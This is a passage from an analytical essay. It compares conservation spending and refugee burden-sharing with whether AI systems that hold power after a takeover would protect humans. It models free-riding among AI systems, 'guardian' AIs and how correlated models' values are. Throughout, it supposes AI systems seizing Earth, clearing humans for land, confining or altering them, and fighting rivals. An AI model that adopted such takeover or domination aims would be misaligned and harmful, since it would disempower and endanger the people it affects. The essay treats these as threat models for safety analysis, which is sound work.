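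Small increases in spending could have reduced losses much further. In the model, another 5 million international dollars a year would have cut Peru's losses by 54 per cent. Waldron and colleagues warn that an unmeasured factor that tends to accompany spending might explain part of the effect.

### Species that got little help

Donors concentrate on a few species. Among the 211 birds that McCarthy and colleagues studied, the median species received $65,000 a year and the best-funded one $15.2 million. Only seven species got more than 90 per cent of what they needed. One would expect this if each donor had a favourite cause, as in Chung's model, and some species were nobody's favourite.

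Even species close to extinction often receive no direct help. In *Inevitable fates?*, Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026) traced every bird and mammal species known to have fallen below 50 wild animals at some point since 1950. Of the 141 species whose outcome they could judge, only 51 had received direct help, such as predator control or captive breeding.

| | Species that got direct help | Species that did not |
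|---|---|---|
| Number | 51 | 90 |
| Recovered to at least 100 animals | 61% | 2% |
| Died out | 12% | 37% |

Conservationists may have chosen to help the species with the best prospects, so help probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But cost is a poor explanation for the neglect. The estimates by McCarthy and colleagues come to about $1.1 million a year per bird species. At that price, helping all 90 neglected species at once would cost about $100 million a year, or roughly a millionth of world output. Some of them were probably beyond saving, and in some cases nobody knew in time how few were left. Still, this is strong evidence that people can care about a group of species, have ample money to save them, and not do it.

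A single owner can be enough to save a species. Père David's deer, a Chinese species, survived because the Duke of Bedford gathered some of the last animals from European zoos on his English estate around 1900, while the remaining deer in China died. Every one alive today descends from his herd. The duke needed no agreement with anyone, and because he got to keep the deer, he was less tempted to leave the job to somebody else. Some of their descendants returned to China in 1985, but Bolam and colleagues still classed the species as extinct in the wild.

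The Mauritius kestrel, a small falcon, was down to four wild birds in 1974. The environmentalist Norman Myers suggested that conservationists might abandon it and spend the money on birds with better prospects. A few conservation groups and the Mauritian government worked to save it anyway, and by the late 1990s there were 350 to 500 kestrels. The number had fallen below 250 by 2021.

The baiji, a dolphin that lived only in China's Yangtze River, was not saved. Researchers proposed moving the survivors to a lake cut off from the main river, but nobody did so in time, and a search in 2006 found none. Smith and colleagues report that the idea of giving up on hopeless cases probably helped reduce efforts to save it. Nobody knows for certain what a rescue would have cost or whether it would have worked. If it had cost as much as saving the most expensive bird in the 2012 estimates, it would have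 taken less than a millionth of world output.

### Paying on one side and destroying on the other

Only some of the losses happen because people neglect to rescue a species. Most declines happen because people clear land, hunt, fish or pollute, and conservation spending seldom stops these activities. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* reviews land vertebrates between 1980 and 2008 and counts 928 real changes in extinction risk, of which 68 were improvements. Nearly all of those 68 were due to conservation, but more than twelve species got worse for every one that got better.

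Governments pay for some of this destruction. The UN Environment Programme estimates that environmentally harmful public subsidies came to $2.4 trillion in 2023, according to Eco-Business' *Harmful investments outpace nature protection by 30 to 1* (2026). That is 26 to 32 times what the world spends on biodiversity from all sources. The comparison is crude, since the total includes subsidies for fossil fuels, transport and construction, and much of that money never threatens a particular species. But even if only a tenth of the subsidies did, that tenth would be more than twice what the world spends on protection.

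In 2022, governments agreed to cut harmful subsidies and other incentives by at least $500 billion a year by 2030. At COP17 they encouraged each other to move faster but did not agree on specific measures for farming. Miljö & Utveckling reports that Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed stronger wording and that India wanted to delete the paragraph. Down To Earth's *CBD COP17* reports that the world is on course to meet only one of the agreement's 23 targets.

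In Waldron and colleagues' model, economic growth and the spread of farming generally increase biodiversity losses, so a country that doesn't limit these pressures has to spend more on conservation to get the same result. Halving Peru's losses would have taken an extra 4.6 million international dollars a year under the pressures of 1992–2003, but 5.7 million under those of 2001–2012.

Some species now depend on people permanently. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* notes that a growing number survive only because of constant attention and funding. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* finds that targeted work has prevented extinctions but that few species have fully recovered, and that full recovery would take action across whole landscapes.

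AI systems could treat humans in the same way. They might spend far more than a billionth of their resources on food and shelter for humans while their own industries made Earth steadily less habitable. Humans could survive for as long as this support continued, much as a rare bird survives on supplementary food and nest boxes. The hopeful argument is about whether AI systems would support humans. Conservation suggests that it is at least as important whether they would limit the industries that harm them, and that willingness to provide support is poor evidence that they would.

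A government can enforce restraint within its own borders. The United States has protected threatened species by law since 1973. *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the law has prevented about 291 extinctions, while four protected species have certainly died out and another 22 may have. All four researchers work for an organisation that campaigns for endangered species, so the estimate may be too high. The law binds even people who don't care about the species, which no voluntary fund can do.

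### How far humans resemble AI systems

In some ways the comparison is unfair to AI systems. Saving species and sites would take about a thousandth of world output, which is a million times the share of their resources that AI systems with billions of galaxies would need to keep humans alive. Humans also have to live and farm on the same land as the species they might save, whereas AI systems could eventually build almost everything in space. Until they can, though, they might remove humans to use the land, much as farmers clear a forest.

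Humans also have to divide their attention among more than 10,000 threatened species, while AI systems would have only one human species to consider, which made them and wrote most of what they learned from. They would be unlikely to overlook humans the way people overlooked many of the species that disappeared. If they cared about some species more than others, humans might be among those they cared about most.

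In other ways the comparison overstates how willing AI systems would be to pay for human survival. People need nature, so they spend money on it partly out of self-interest. McCarthy and colleagues cite estimates that the world loses natural services, such as clean water and pollination, worth $2 trillion to $6.6 trillion every year. Eva Zabey, who heads the non-profit Business for Nature, said of the 2026 summit that it "isn't primarily a story about conservation" but about economics and security. AI systems that needed nothing from humans would have only their concern for humans as a reason to keep them alive, and that concern might be much weaker than people's concern for wildlife.

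Conservationists also have a very low standard for success. Smith and colleagues counted a species as recovered once it reached 100 animals. Nine of the species that Bolam and colleagues counted as saved had existed only in captivity for at least part of the period. By these standards, AI systems that kept 100 people in an enclosure and let the other 8 billion die would count as having saved humanity. People who care about a species may even kill animals to protect it, such as by poisoning the rats on an island to save its birds. An AI that cared about humanity in this way could be very dangerous to individual humans.

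Finally, people sometimes prefer an altered species to the original. They bred dogs from wolves, and there are now hundreds of millions of dogs and perhaps a quarter of a million wolves. Soares fears that AI systems might likewise prefer humans they had changed to suit themselves. Conservation is some evidence against this, since its supporters pay to keep wild species much as they are, but far more people want a dog than would pay to protect a wolf.

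## Refugee protection as a comparison

Refugee protection is closer to the AI case than conservation is, in that governments are deciding what to do about people. Most governments say they want refugees to be safe, and most have joined the 1951 Refugee Convention or its 1967 protocol. A refugee who is safe in Uganda satisfies that wish just as well as one who is safe in Norway. So a government can sincerely want refugees protected and still prefer that another country protect them.

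### Why states leave refugees to each other

Suhrke (1998), in *Burden-sharing during refugee emergencies*, applies the theory of collective action to refugee protection, which she treats as an international public good. When one state admits refugees, people escape danger and disorder doesn't spread. Other states want this too, so each has a reason to free-ride. Suhrke notes that governments have had some success with agreements to share the work in defence and environmental policy, but sharing the work of protecting refugees has proved harder.

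Alexander Betts replied in 2003 that hosting refugees produces several benefits at once, which economists call "joint products", and that some of them go only to the host. A host may gain workers, aid money, a calmer border or influence over the country the refugees fled.

A small example (not Betts's own) shows how this changes the prediction. Let k be what it costs a state to host a group of refugees, w what it is worth to that state that the group is safe anywhere, and b what the state gains only if it is the host. If no other state would take the group, it hosts them when

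w + b > k.

If another state would take them, it hosts them only when

b > k.

Suppose k = 10 and w = 1. A state with no private benefit (b = 0) turns the refugees away. If b = 9.5, the state takes them only if nobody else will, and if b = 12, it takes them whatever the others do. In Suhrke's account, protection comes from the states that value it most, while in Betts's it can come from states that care very little but have something to gain.

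For AI systems that needed nothing from humans, b would usually be zero. This puts them in the situation Suhrke describes and makes some of the refugee protection we see poor evidence of what they would do.

### Where refugees end up

According to UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026), the UN refugee agency's annual count, there were 35.6 million refugees and people in similar need at the end of 2025. About 65 per cent lived in a country bordering their own. Low- and middle-income countries hosted 68 per cent, and the least developed countries alone hosted 26 per cent, or 9.4 million people.

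The public-goods model predicts that large states will carry more than their proportional share, but this is wrong for hosting refugees. Six countries host 36 per cent of all refugees: Colombia, Germany, Türkiye, Uganda, Iran and Chad. Neither the United States nor China, the two largest economies, is among them. Chad hosts 1.5 million refugees and Germany 2.7 million, but Germany's economy is roughly 250 times as large, so Chad hosts more than 100 times as many refugees per dollar of GDP.

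Resettlement is a fairer test of the model, because governments choose to bring refugees from elsewhere and distance matters less. UNHCR estimated that 2.9 million refugees needed resettlement in 2025. Only 81,800 arrived that way, about one for every 35 who needed it. Canada, which produces about 2 per cent of world output, took 38,800 of them, or 47 per cent. Australia took 18,800, and the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, took 11,500, or 14 per cent. The difference is partly because the total includes refugees who came through sponsorship, which mainly Canada and Australia report.

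The total fell by more than half in a year, from 188,800 in 2024, largely because the United States admitted far fewer people, and the other countries did not make up the difference. If those countries were pure altruists with room to spare, we would expect them to have responded to the American cut by taking more people.

Refugee funding fits the model better. The United States had been giving about 40 per cent of UNHCR's funds, well above its share of world output, but this left the agency dependent on one donor. In October 2025 Filippo Grandi, then the head of UNHCR, told governments that it expected to end the year with about $3.9 billion, a quarter less than the year before. Its budget was about $10.6 billion, or roughly one part in 10,000 of world output. Governments that say they want refugees to be safe left more than 60 per cent of that budget unpaid, although host countries also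 spend a great deal on refugees outside the agency.

A state that hosts few refugees may still be contributing in another way. Thielemann and Dewan, in *Why States Don't Defect*, suggest that countries specialise in what they do best. Some send peacekeepers, which may keep people from having to flee, and others shelter refugees. This is a reasonable argument against treating every low hosting figure as free-riding, but it doesn't explain why the poorest countries should be best at housing people.

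### Why the nearest country helps

Distance explains which countries take in refugees better than wealth or concern does. When refugees reach a border, the government there must either let them in or force them back, and international law forbids returning them to danger. A government on another continent doesn't break that law by failing to fly them out. The law is therefore more like a rule against killing than a duty to rescue, and in practice it applies mostly to neighboring countries.

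Policy, as well as location, can affect how many refugees a country hosts. Germany is the only one of the six largest hosts that doesn't border a country that large numbers of its refugees fled. *Why refugee burden-sharing initiatives fail* describes Germany's 2015 decision to open its borders to Syrians as a puzzle for traditional approaches, because a policy choice had greatly changed how many people came.

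The neighbours are also in a weak position to ask for help. Betts (2008) analyses relations between rich northern states and poorer southern ones as a "suasion game", in which the stronger side has little reason to cooperate and the weaker side depends on its cooperation. The weaker side can accept whatever the stronger one offers, or wreck the arrangement and end up worse off. Betts finds that northern states have still sometimes paid for protection in the south, mainly when they saw it as connected to something else they wanted, such as security or less migration.

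Humans would already be living on Earth rather than arriving at an AI's border, as refugees do. The AI system that controlled the Earth's surface would be in the position of the neighbouring state. To use the land for something else, it would have to remove the people on it, so even a mild reluctance to kill would give it some reason to leave them alone. More distant systems could have the same reluctance and satisfy it by doing nothing.

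### Indochina, 1979

After the communist victories of 1975, hundreds of thousands of people fled Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, many of them by boat. In June 1979 Malaysia, Thailand and their neighbours announced that they would accept no more refugees. Malaysia had already been towing boats back out to sea.

The next month, 65 governments met in Geneva and reached a bargain. Distant countries raised their resettlement offers from 125,000 places to 260,000 and promised about $160 million. Neighbouring countries agreed to keep letting people land, on the understanding that most would soon leave. Vietnam agreed to try to stop illegal departures. Over the following 18 months, other countries resettled more than 450,000 people from the region's camps.

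Governments contributed for several reasons. The United States had fought in Vietnam, felt some responsibility for the people who had been on its side, and wanted to show that people were fleeing communism. Television viewers had watched refugees drown. The neighbours' refusal was also believable. As we saw earlier, the party that cares most about a public good is badly placed to threaten to withdraw it, but the neighbours cared less about the refugees than the Americans did, so their threat worked. In Betts's terms, they had shown that they were willing to wreck the arrangement.

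Ineli-Ciger's *Why Do States Share The Burden During Refugee Emergencies?* (2015) examines two later cases that she considers crucial in resolving refugee crises. One is the Comprehensive Plan of Action of 1989, a second Indochina agreement, under which governments resettled people they recognised as refugees and sent many of the others home. The other is the evacuation of refugees from Macedonia during the Kosovo war in 1999. Macedonia was reluctant to keep its border open unless other countries took in some of the refugees, and 28 countries took nearly 96,000. NATO was fighting the war and needed Macedonia's cooperation, so its members had their own reasons to agree.

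AI systems could strike a similar bargain. If the system that controlled the Earth cared little about humans and other systems cared somewhat more, it could demand compensation for leaving humans alone, and the others might pay. But the Indochina bargain came only after people had drowned, and it relied on a superpower with political reasons to lead.

### The European Union's solidarity pool

The European Union has tried to make sharing compulsory through its Pact on Migration and Asylum, which has applied since 12 June 2026. The country where asylum seekers first arrive remains responsible for most of them, but the other members must help through an annual "solidarity pool". Libnanews' *Asile : l'Union européenne s'accorde sur la solidarité migratoire pour 2027* explains that half of each country's share is based on its population and half on its GDP. A country can take in asylum seekers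 from another member, pay, or provide staff and equipment. Taking in one person counts the same as paying €20,000.

The 2026 figures below come from Genovese's *How EU countries watered down 'solidarity' plans to relocate asylum seekers* (2026), and the 2027 pledges come from 444's *Közel tízmillió euró értékű segítséget ajánlott fel Magyarország az EU migrációs alapjába* (2026).

| | 2026 | 2027 |
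|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the law | 30,000 people or €600 million | 30,000 people or €600 million |
| Total that ministers agreed | 21,000 people or €420 million | 30,000 people or €600 million |
| People pledged | 8,878 | 10,732 |
| Money pledged | €76 million | €139 million, plus €18 million in other help |
| Pledges as a share of the agreed total | 60% | 62% |

Ministers in the Council of the EU set the 2026 total below the legal minimum. One reason they gave was that the scheme would start only in June (Council of the EU, 2025). That is a fair point, and applying it strictly would have cut the minimum to about 17,000. Spain formally objected that the total departed from the law, and Spain and Cyprus abstained.

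The bigger reduction came from ministers counting the shares of Spain, Italy, Greece and Cyprus towards the total, even though these countries were due to receive help. Spain's share was €42 million, but it did not have to pay any of it. Hungary and Slovakia refused to contribute anything, and by June the European Commission had not penalised them.

Even fewer people will move than the pledges suggest, because a country can meet its share by taking over the cases of asylum seekers who have already travelled there from the country where they first arrived. Genovese reports that Germany and France were expected to do this, and that fewer than 1,000 people would physically transfer in 2026. About 669,000 people applied for asylum in the EU in 2025.

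For 2027, ministers kept to the full minimum. Germany's share is 21.642 per cent, and it pledged 5,000 people and €29.86 million, together worth almost exactly that share of €600 million. France pledged 4,753 people, its exact share of 30,000. So the two largest economies are contributing in proportion and no more, much as NATO members did when they bought pipelines under a fixed formula.

The pledges reach only 62 per cent because some countries owe little or nothing and no others took over their shares. The four countries receiving help owe nothing in practice. The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* reports that Austria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia and Poland also won full exemptions, while Bulgaria needs to provide only ten places. This resembles the earlier example in which 600 AI systems each paid one equal share and covered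 60 per cent of the cost, although they could have afforded the rest.

Compulsion did have some effect. Hungary, under a new government and facing possible legal action, offered €9.96 million in help for 2027, and Slovakia offered €5.9 million, though neither will take any asylum seekers.

### Paying and admitting

Hungary's change of policy fits a wider pattern. Of the 19 countries that had to contribute in 2026, only seven agreed to take people, and nine offered money alone. The Netherlands, which had refused to receive new asylum seekers under the scheme, promised €21.9 million, according to Agence Europe's *Annual solidarity pool under 'Pact'*. The whole €600 million is only about 1/30,000 of the EU's annual output, and governments can divide it as finely as they like.

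Governments find it harder to share the admission of refugees than the cost of supporting them. Voters notice new arrivals far more than a line in the budget, and EUobserver reports that governments increasingly describe migration as an existential threat to security. The Migration Policy Institute also distinguishes financial burden-sharing, mostly through UNHCR, from "physical" burden-sharing, in which states disperse the refugees among themselves. Governments dispersed Hungarian refugees this way in 1956, Chileans in 1973 and Vietnamese from 1979.

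One response is to let reluctant countries pay willing ones. In *Refugee Burden-Sharing*, Schuck (2013) returns to his 1997 proposal that each state have a quota of refugees and be allowed to pay another state to take them. This could protect more people without more political opposition, but only if some countries are willing to take refugees for payment. If every country preferred to pay, the refugees would have nowhere to live.

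AI systems would face the same division between paying and making room. Any of them could send energy or materials, but only the system that held the Earth could leave it habitable. Suppose that one of 1,000 equal systems would lose a twentieth of its holdings by leaving people's land alone, which is 5 × 10⁻⁵ of all resources. If every system would give up one part in 100 million of its holdings to save humans, all 1,000 together would offer

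1,000 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁸

of all resources. That is one five-thousandth of what the holder of the Earth would need as compensation. Years later, once the Earth's surface was worth only a billionth of everything, the same offer would be ten times what was needed. (These figures are invented.) So a system's location may matter most soon after a takeover, when leaving the Earth alone is expensive and the other systems can least afford to pay for it.

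### What refugees have that humans might not

Refugees can move to another country. In 2025 almost 5.4 million people fled across a border, and some could choose between countries. Humans under AI rule could reach a kinder system only if the system that held them let them go and another let them in. The 68.7 million people displaced within their own countries may be a better comparison, since they still live under the government that failed to protect them or drove them from their homes.

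Refugees can also move between countries, so a country that treats them well may attract more of them. This gives each country an incentive to be slightly less welcoming than its neighbours. An AI system that treated humans well would not have to worry about attracting more from elsewhere. The humans would already be there, and their number would stay fairly steady unless AI systems allowed rapid population growth.

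Many refugees can also work, which gives their hosts a private benefit of the kind Betts describes. Humans whose labour was worthless to AI systems couldn't offer that benefit. They also wouldn't have a home country to return to, whereas nearly 4.4 million refugees returned to theirs in 2025. Hosts of refugees can at least hope that their commitment is temporary, although 70 per cent of refugees have been in exile as part of a group displaced for five years or more.

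AI systems wouldn't answer to voters, which could make them either more or less willing to protect humans than governments are to protect refugees. Much of the resistance to admitting refugees comes from voters who fear for their jobs, their safety or their way of life. But voters have also pushed governments to help, and after 1979 churches and neighbourhood groups in Canada sponsored tens of thousands of Indochinese refugees themselves. An AI that cared slightly about humans would have no public urging it to do more.

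Law restrains governments somewhat, even when they resent it. Refugees can go to court, and courts have stopped governments from deporting people to danger. The EU's scheme is weak because ministers can reinterpret the rules they are supposed to follow, as they did with the minimum for 2026. Humans under AI rule would be worse off than refugees unless the AI systems had made laws protecting humans and had some reason to enforce those laws against each other. Refugees at least have governments, lawyers and fellow citizens of their own species who can speak for them.

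## One strongly caring AI or slight care in all of them

Père David's deer survived because one owner cared about them a great deal, while refugees depend on many governments that each care a little. Humans might likewise depend on one AI that would give up a lot to protect them, or on every AI system caring about them slightly.

### The same concern, concentrated or spread

Suppose 10,000 AI systems own equal shares of all resources and would together give up a millionth of the total to keep humans alive. That is 1,000 times the billionth usually estimated to be needed. If only one system cares about humans, it would give up 1 per cent of what it owns, whereas if all of them care equally, each would give up only a millionth.

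The table compares the two cases, assuming each system decides alone. The figures are illustrative, and the odds for defence come from Tullock's contest model.

| Task | One guardian | Slight concern in all 10,000 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep | The guardian pays the whole cost | Each would pay at most a tenth of the cost, so none pays alone |
| Pausing growth for a month | The others pause only if the guardian compensates them | Nobody pauses alone, but all would accept a joint pause |
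| Defence against a rival that wants Earth's resources | Humans survive 99.9% of the time | Humans survive 9% of the time |
| Defence against a rival that would lose 6% of its holdings by sparing humans | Humans survive 14% of the time | Humans survive about once in 60,000 times |

The one strongly caring AI does much better at upkeep and defence, though the slightly caring systems could match it if they acted together. Slight care wouldn't even stop these systems from attacking, because Earth's resources would be worth one part in 100,000 of a single system's holdings, ten times what it would give up for humans.

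Slight concern in every system works better than strong concern in one when protecting humans requires all the systems to hold back. If they all pause for a month, they lose only one part in 60 billion, so each would care enough to agree if the others did. A single caring system would have to persuade 9,999 indifferent ones. Compensating them for their actual losses would take very little, but any of them could demand more by threatening to spoil the pause. If each demanded a millionth of its own holdings, the caring system would have to hand over everything it was willing to give.

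### One success or twenty

Suppose there are 20 AI systems and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of caring strongly enough to be a guardian. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If every system must hold back, all 20 must care enough to do so. Even if each has a 90 per cent chance of caring that much, the chance that all of them do is only

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

For the overall chance to reach 64 per cent, each system would need a 98 per cent chance of holding back. If any 18 systems could force the other two to hold back, the overall chance would rise from 12 to 68 per cent with no change in each system's own chance.

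These odds assume that the systems are independent, which is unlikely if their training is similar. Twenty copies of one model might all care or all fail to care. The table shows how the odds change if 20 systems amount to fewer independent draws.

| Independent draws | At least one cares strongly (5% each) | All care enough to hold back (90% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 12% |
| 5 | 23% | 59% |
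| 3 | 14% | 73% |
| 2 | 10% | 81% |
| 1 | 5% | 90% |

The more alike AI systems are, the less likely it is that at least one cares strongly about humans, and the more likely it is that all of them care at least slightly. Greenblatt estimates a 30 per cent chance of strong motivation and an 85 per cent chance of at least slight motivation. If those chances applied independently to each of 20 systems, at least one would almost certainly care strongly, but there would be only a 4 per cent chance that all 20 cared at all. If the systems were all alike, the chances would stay at 30 and 85 per cent.

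### How alike today's models are

Researchers have mostly studied whether models make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related. A majority vote matched the usual human answer 72 per cent of the time. If the models had made errors at the same rates but independently, the vote would have matched about 94 per cent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent models would almost never all be wrong on the same pair.

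Kohli estimates how many independent votes k models are worth with the formula

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. Kohli measured ρ at 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, 20 models would be worth 2.4, and no number of models could be worth more than 2.6.

Choosing models from different developers lowered the correlation only a little, from about 0.44 for two models from the same developer to 0.39 for two from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check shopping data, found a larger gap, 0.53 against 0.34, but its 21 judges were still equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found slightly more independence, with ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

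Forecasts are even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Better models may not reduce this correlation, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

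So 20 systems might amount to two or three draws. This conversion is rough because Kohli's formula measures how much information a group of votes contains, not how often all the systems succeed or fail together. A standard statistical model with the same correlation (the beta-binomial) gives a 21 per cent chance of at least one guardian and a 62 per cent chance that all 20 hold back.

Errors also differ from values, and the evidence on whether models share values is mixed. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models had more similar preferences, and suggested that shared training data was a cause. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) gave models a questionnaire that psychologists use to study moral judgement, and found that more capable models differed more from each other.

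*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences. The researchers gave 12 models from four developers more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and being honest about uncertainty. In more than 70,000 cases, the answers diverged substantially across most models. The models tended to prioritize different values: ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini models, and efficiency for OpenAI's models and Grok. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the results don't show how often models disagree in general.

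Models could differ on such choices and still all refuse to kill people, or all place no value on human survival once in power. None of these studies tested either possibility. If a system's concern for humans depended mainly on its developer, 20 systems from five developers would be closer to five independent draws than to two.

### How long a guardian could keep up

A guardian that spends resources on humans may grow more slowly than its rivals. Suppose every AI economy doubles each year when it reinvests everything, and its growth rate is proportional to how much it reinvests. If a guardian diverts a fraction f of its reinvestment to defence for t years, its size relative to an equal rival falls to

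2^(−f × t).

| Share diverted | Size relative to the rival after 50 years | Time until the guardian is half the rival's size |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 10 years |
| 1% | 71% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 97% | 1,000 years |
| A billionth | Smaller by one part in 29 million | A billion years |

The last two times are theoretical, because such growth couldn't continue for that long. Even 50 doublings would multiply an economy about a million billion times. If energy use doubled every year from today's level, it would exceed the Sun's entire output after about 44 years. Growth would then have to slow or spread to other stars, and the guardian would fall behind more slowly.

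It also matters whether protecting humans takes more resources over time. As we saw earlier, upkeep that starts at a tenth of output and then stays fixed sets growth back by only about eight weeks, which would leave the guardian about 10 per cent smaller than its rival. The guardian falls to 3 per cent only if it keeps diverting a tenth of its output as its economy grows. Feeding a stable human population would not require that, though an arms race could.

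### Whether competition removes those who hold back

Competition might therefore remove strong concern while leaving slight concern almost untouched, which bears on a common argument about AI and natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will vary, some will spread faster than others, and selfish ones will usually win. In his view, even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

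*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that companies and governments that resist pressure to replace humans with AI will eventually lose out to those that don't. This is plausible when keeping humans involved takes a large share of output, as it might for a company that insisted on human workers. But it doesn't follow that an AI would lose out by giving up a billionth of its resources.

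Hendrycks has a stronger point about rules. An AI that will never break the law has fewer options than one that only avoids "getting caught", so a rule can put an AI at a serious disadvantage even if following it usually makes no difference. If a rule against killing forced an AI to pause for a month on ten occasions while a rival kept doubling in size every year, the AI would end up about 56 per cent as large as its rival. An AI that cared only slightly about humans wouldn't fall behind in this way, but only because it would abandon them the first time that sparing them set it back significantly.

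Greenblatt's point that a caring AI can copy its rivals and help humans later is a version of Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that this assumption always holds, because moral rules limit what an AI can copy and the need to protect frail humans creates a "unique vulnerability". A caring AI would have to protect humans while it is still competing with its rivals.

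A guardian could agree with most rivals to limit weapons, since both sides would rather use the resources for something else. Carlsmith points out that this wouldn't work with an AI that wanted growth or weapons for their own sake. The guardian's safety would then depend on whether defence was easier than attack. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence will be easier in space at around 80 per cent. If it is, a guardian with 3 per cent of its rival's resources might survive, but humans on Earth could still be easier to attack than a distant colony.

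Slight concern could also disappear by chance. If it has almost no effect on how well an AI system competes, selection will neither remove nor preserve it. Hendrycks expects AI systems to go through many generations very quickly. If each redesign had an independent 1 per cent chance of dropping the concern, it would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 redesigns. AI systems could check that each successor kept their values, but a system that hardly cared about humans might not check carefully for that concern.

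In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge is more hopeful about competition, because human values evolved under harsh competition and AI systems might develop trust and affection in the same way. A reader replying to *When does competition lead to recognisable values* objects that these might not extend to humans. The objection seems right here, since humans would have nothing to offer in return.

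### What can go wrong with each

A guardian may care strongly about the wrong thing. It might want humans to be happy and alter them until they were, or want them to be safe and never let them leave their shelters. Strong concern makes these mistakes more dangerous, because the guardian would use more resources to get its way. Suppose half of all guardians had subtly wrong values. With 20 independent systems and a 5 per cent chance that each was a guardian, there would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one good guardian and the same chance of at least one bad one.

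Even a guardian with good values might rule humans permanently. If people depended on it for food and protection, they couldn't refuse its orders or easily look for another protector. And if a rival defeated the guardian, no other system would have a reason to step in.

If many AI systems each care slightly about humans, humans have more possible protectors than if one system cares strongly. No single defeat would remove them all, and no system would care enough to spend much of its wealth controlling people's lives. But the systems might free-ride on one another, so that none ever acts on its concern. Similar training could also cause all of them to lack concern at once.

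Forethought argues that if people can coordinate, how strongly they care about a shared goal may matter less than what the goal is. This is encouraging if many AI systems each care slightly about humans. But if their shared goal were happy minds in general, they could coordinate very well and still replace all humans.

### Rules for all and strong concern in a few

A mixture could avoid some of these problems. If almost every system had a firm rule against killing humans, a guardian would face few attackers and could police the systems that lacked the rule. It could also supply food and shelter, which the rule wouldn't require other systems to provide. Hendrycks recommends a similar combination of well-designed motivations, constraints on what AI systems may do, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

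The rule would have to apply to guardians too. A guardian with distorted values could not then kill people to replace them with versions it preferred, though it might still change or confine them. Another rule against controlling humans by force would limit that danger, but it might also prevent a guardian from stopping people about to harm others.

Similarity among the systems makes it more likely that they all have the rule, but less likely that at least one is a guardian. Suppose each of 20 systems has a 99 per cent chance of having the rule and a 5 per cent chance of being a guardian, and that these traits are unrelated. If the systems are independent, the chance that all have the rule and at least one is a guardian is 52 per cent. If they are so alike that they amount to only two independent systems, the chance falls to just under 10 per cent. If they all share the rule or all lack it,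 but vary independently in how strongly they care, the chance is 64 per cent.

Developers could therefore aim to give every model the same prohibition on killing while training a few models to care strongly about humans in deliberately different ways. But the prohibition would have to be close to absolute. Otherwise, systems might break it in a race, and a strongly caring model could face thousands of attackers at once.
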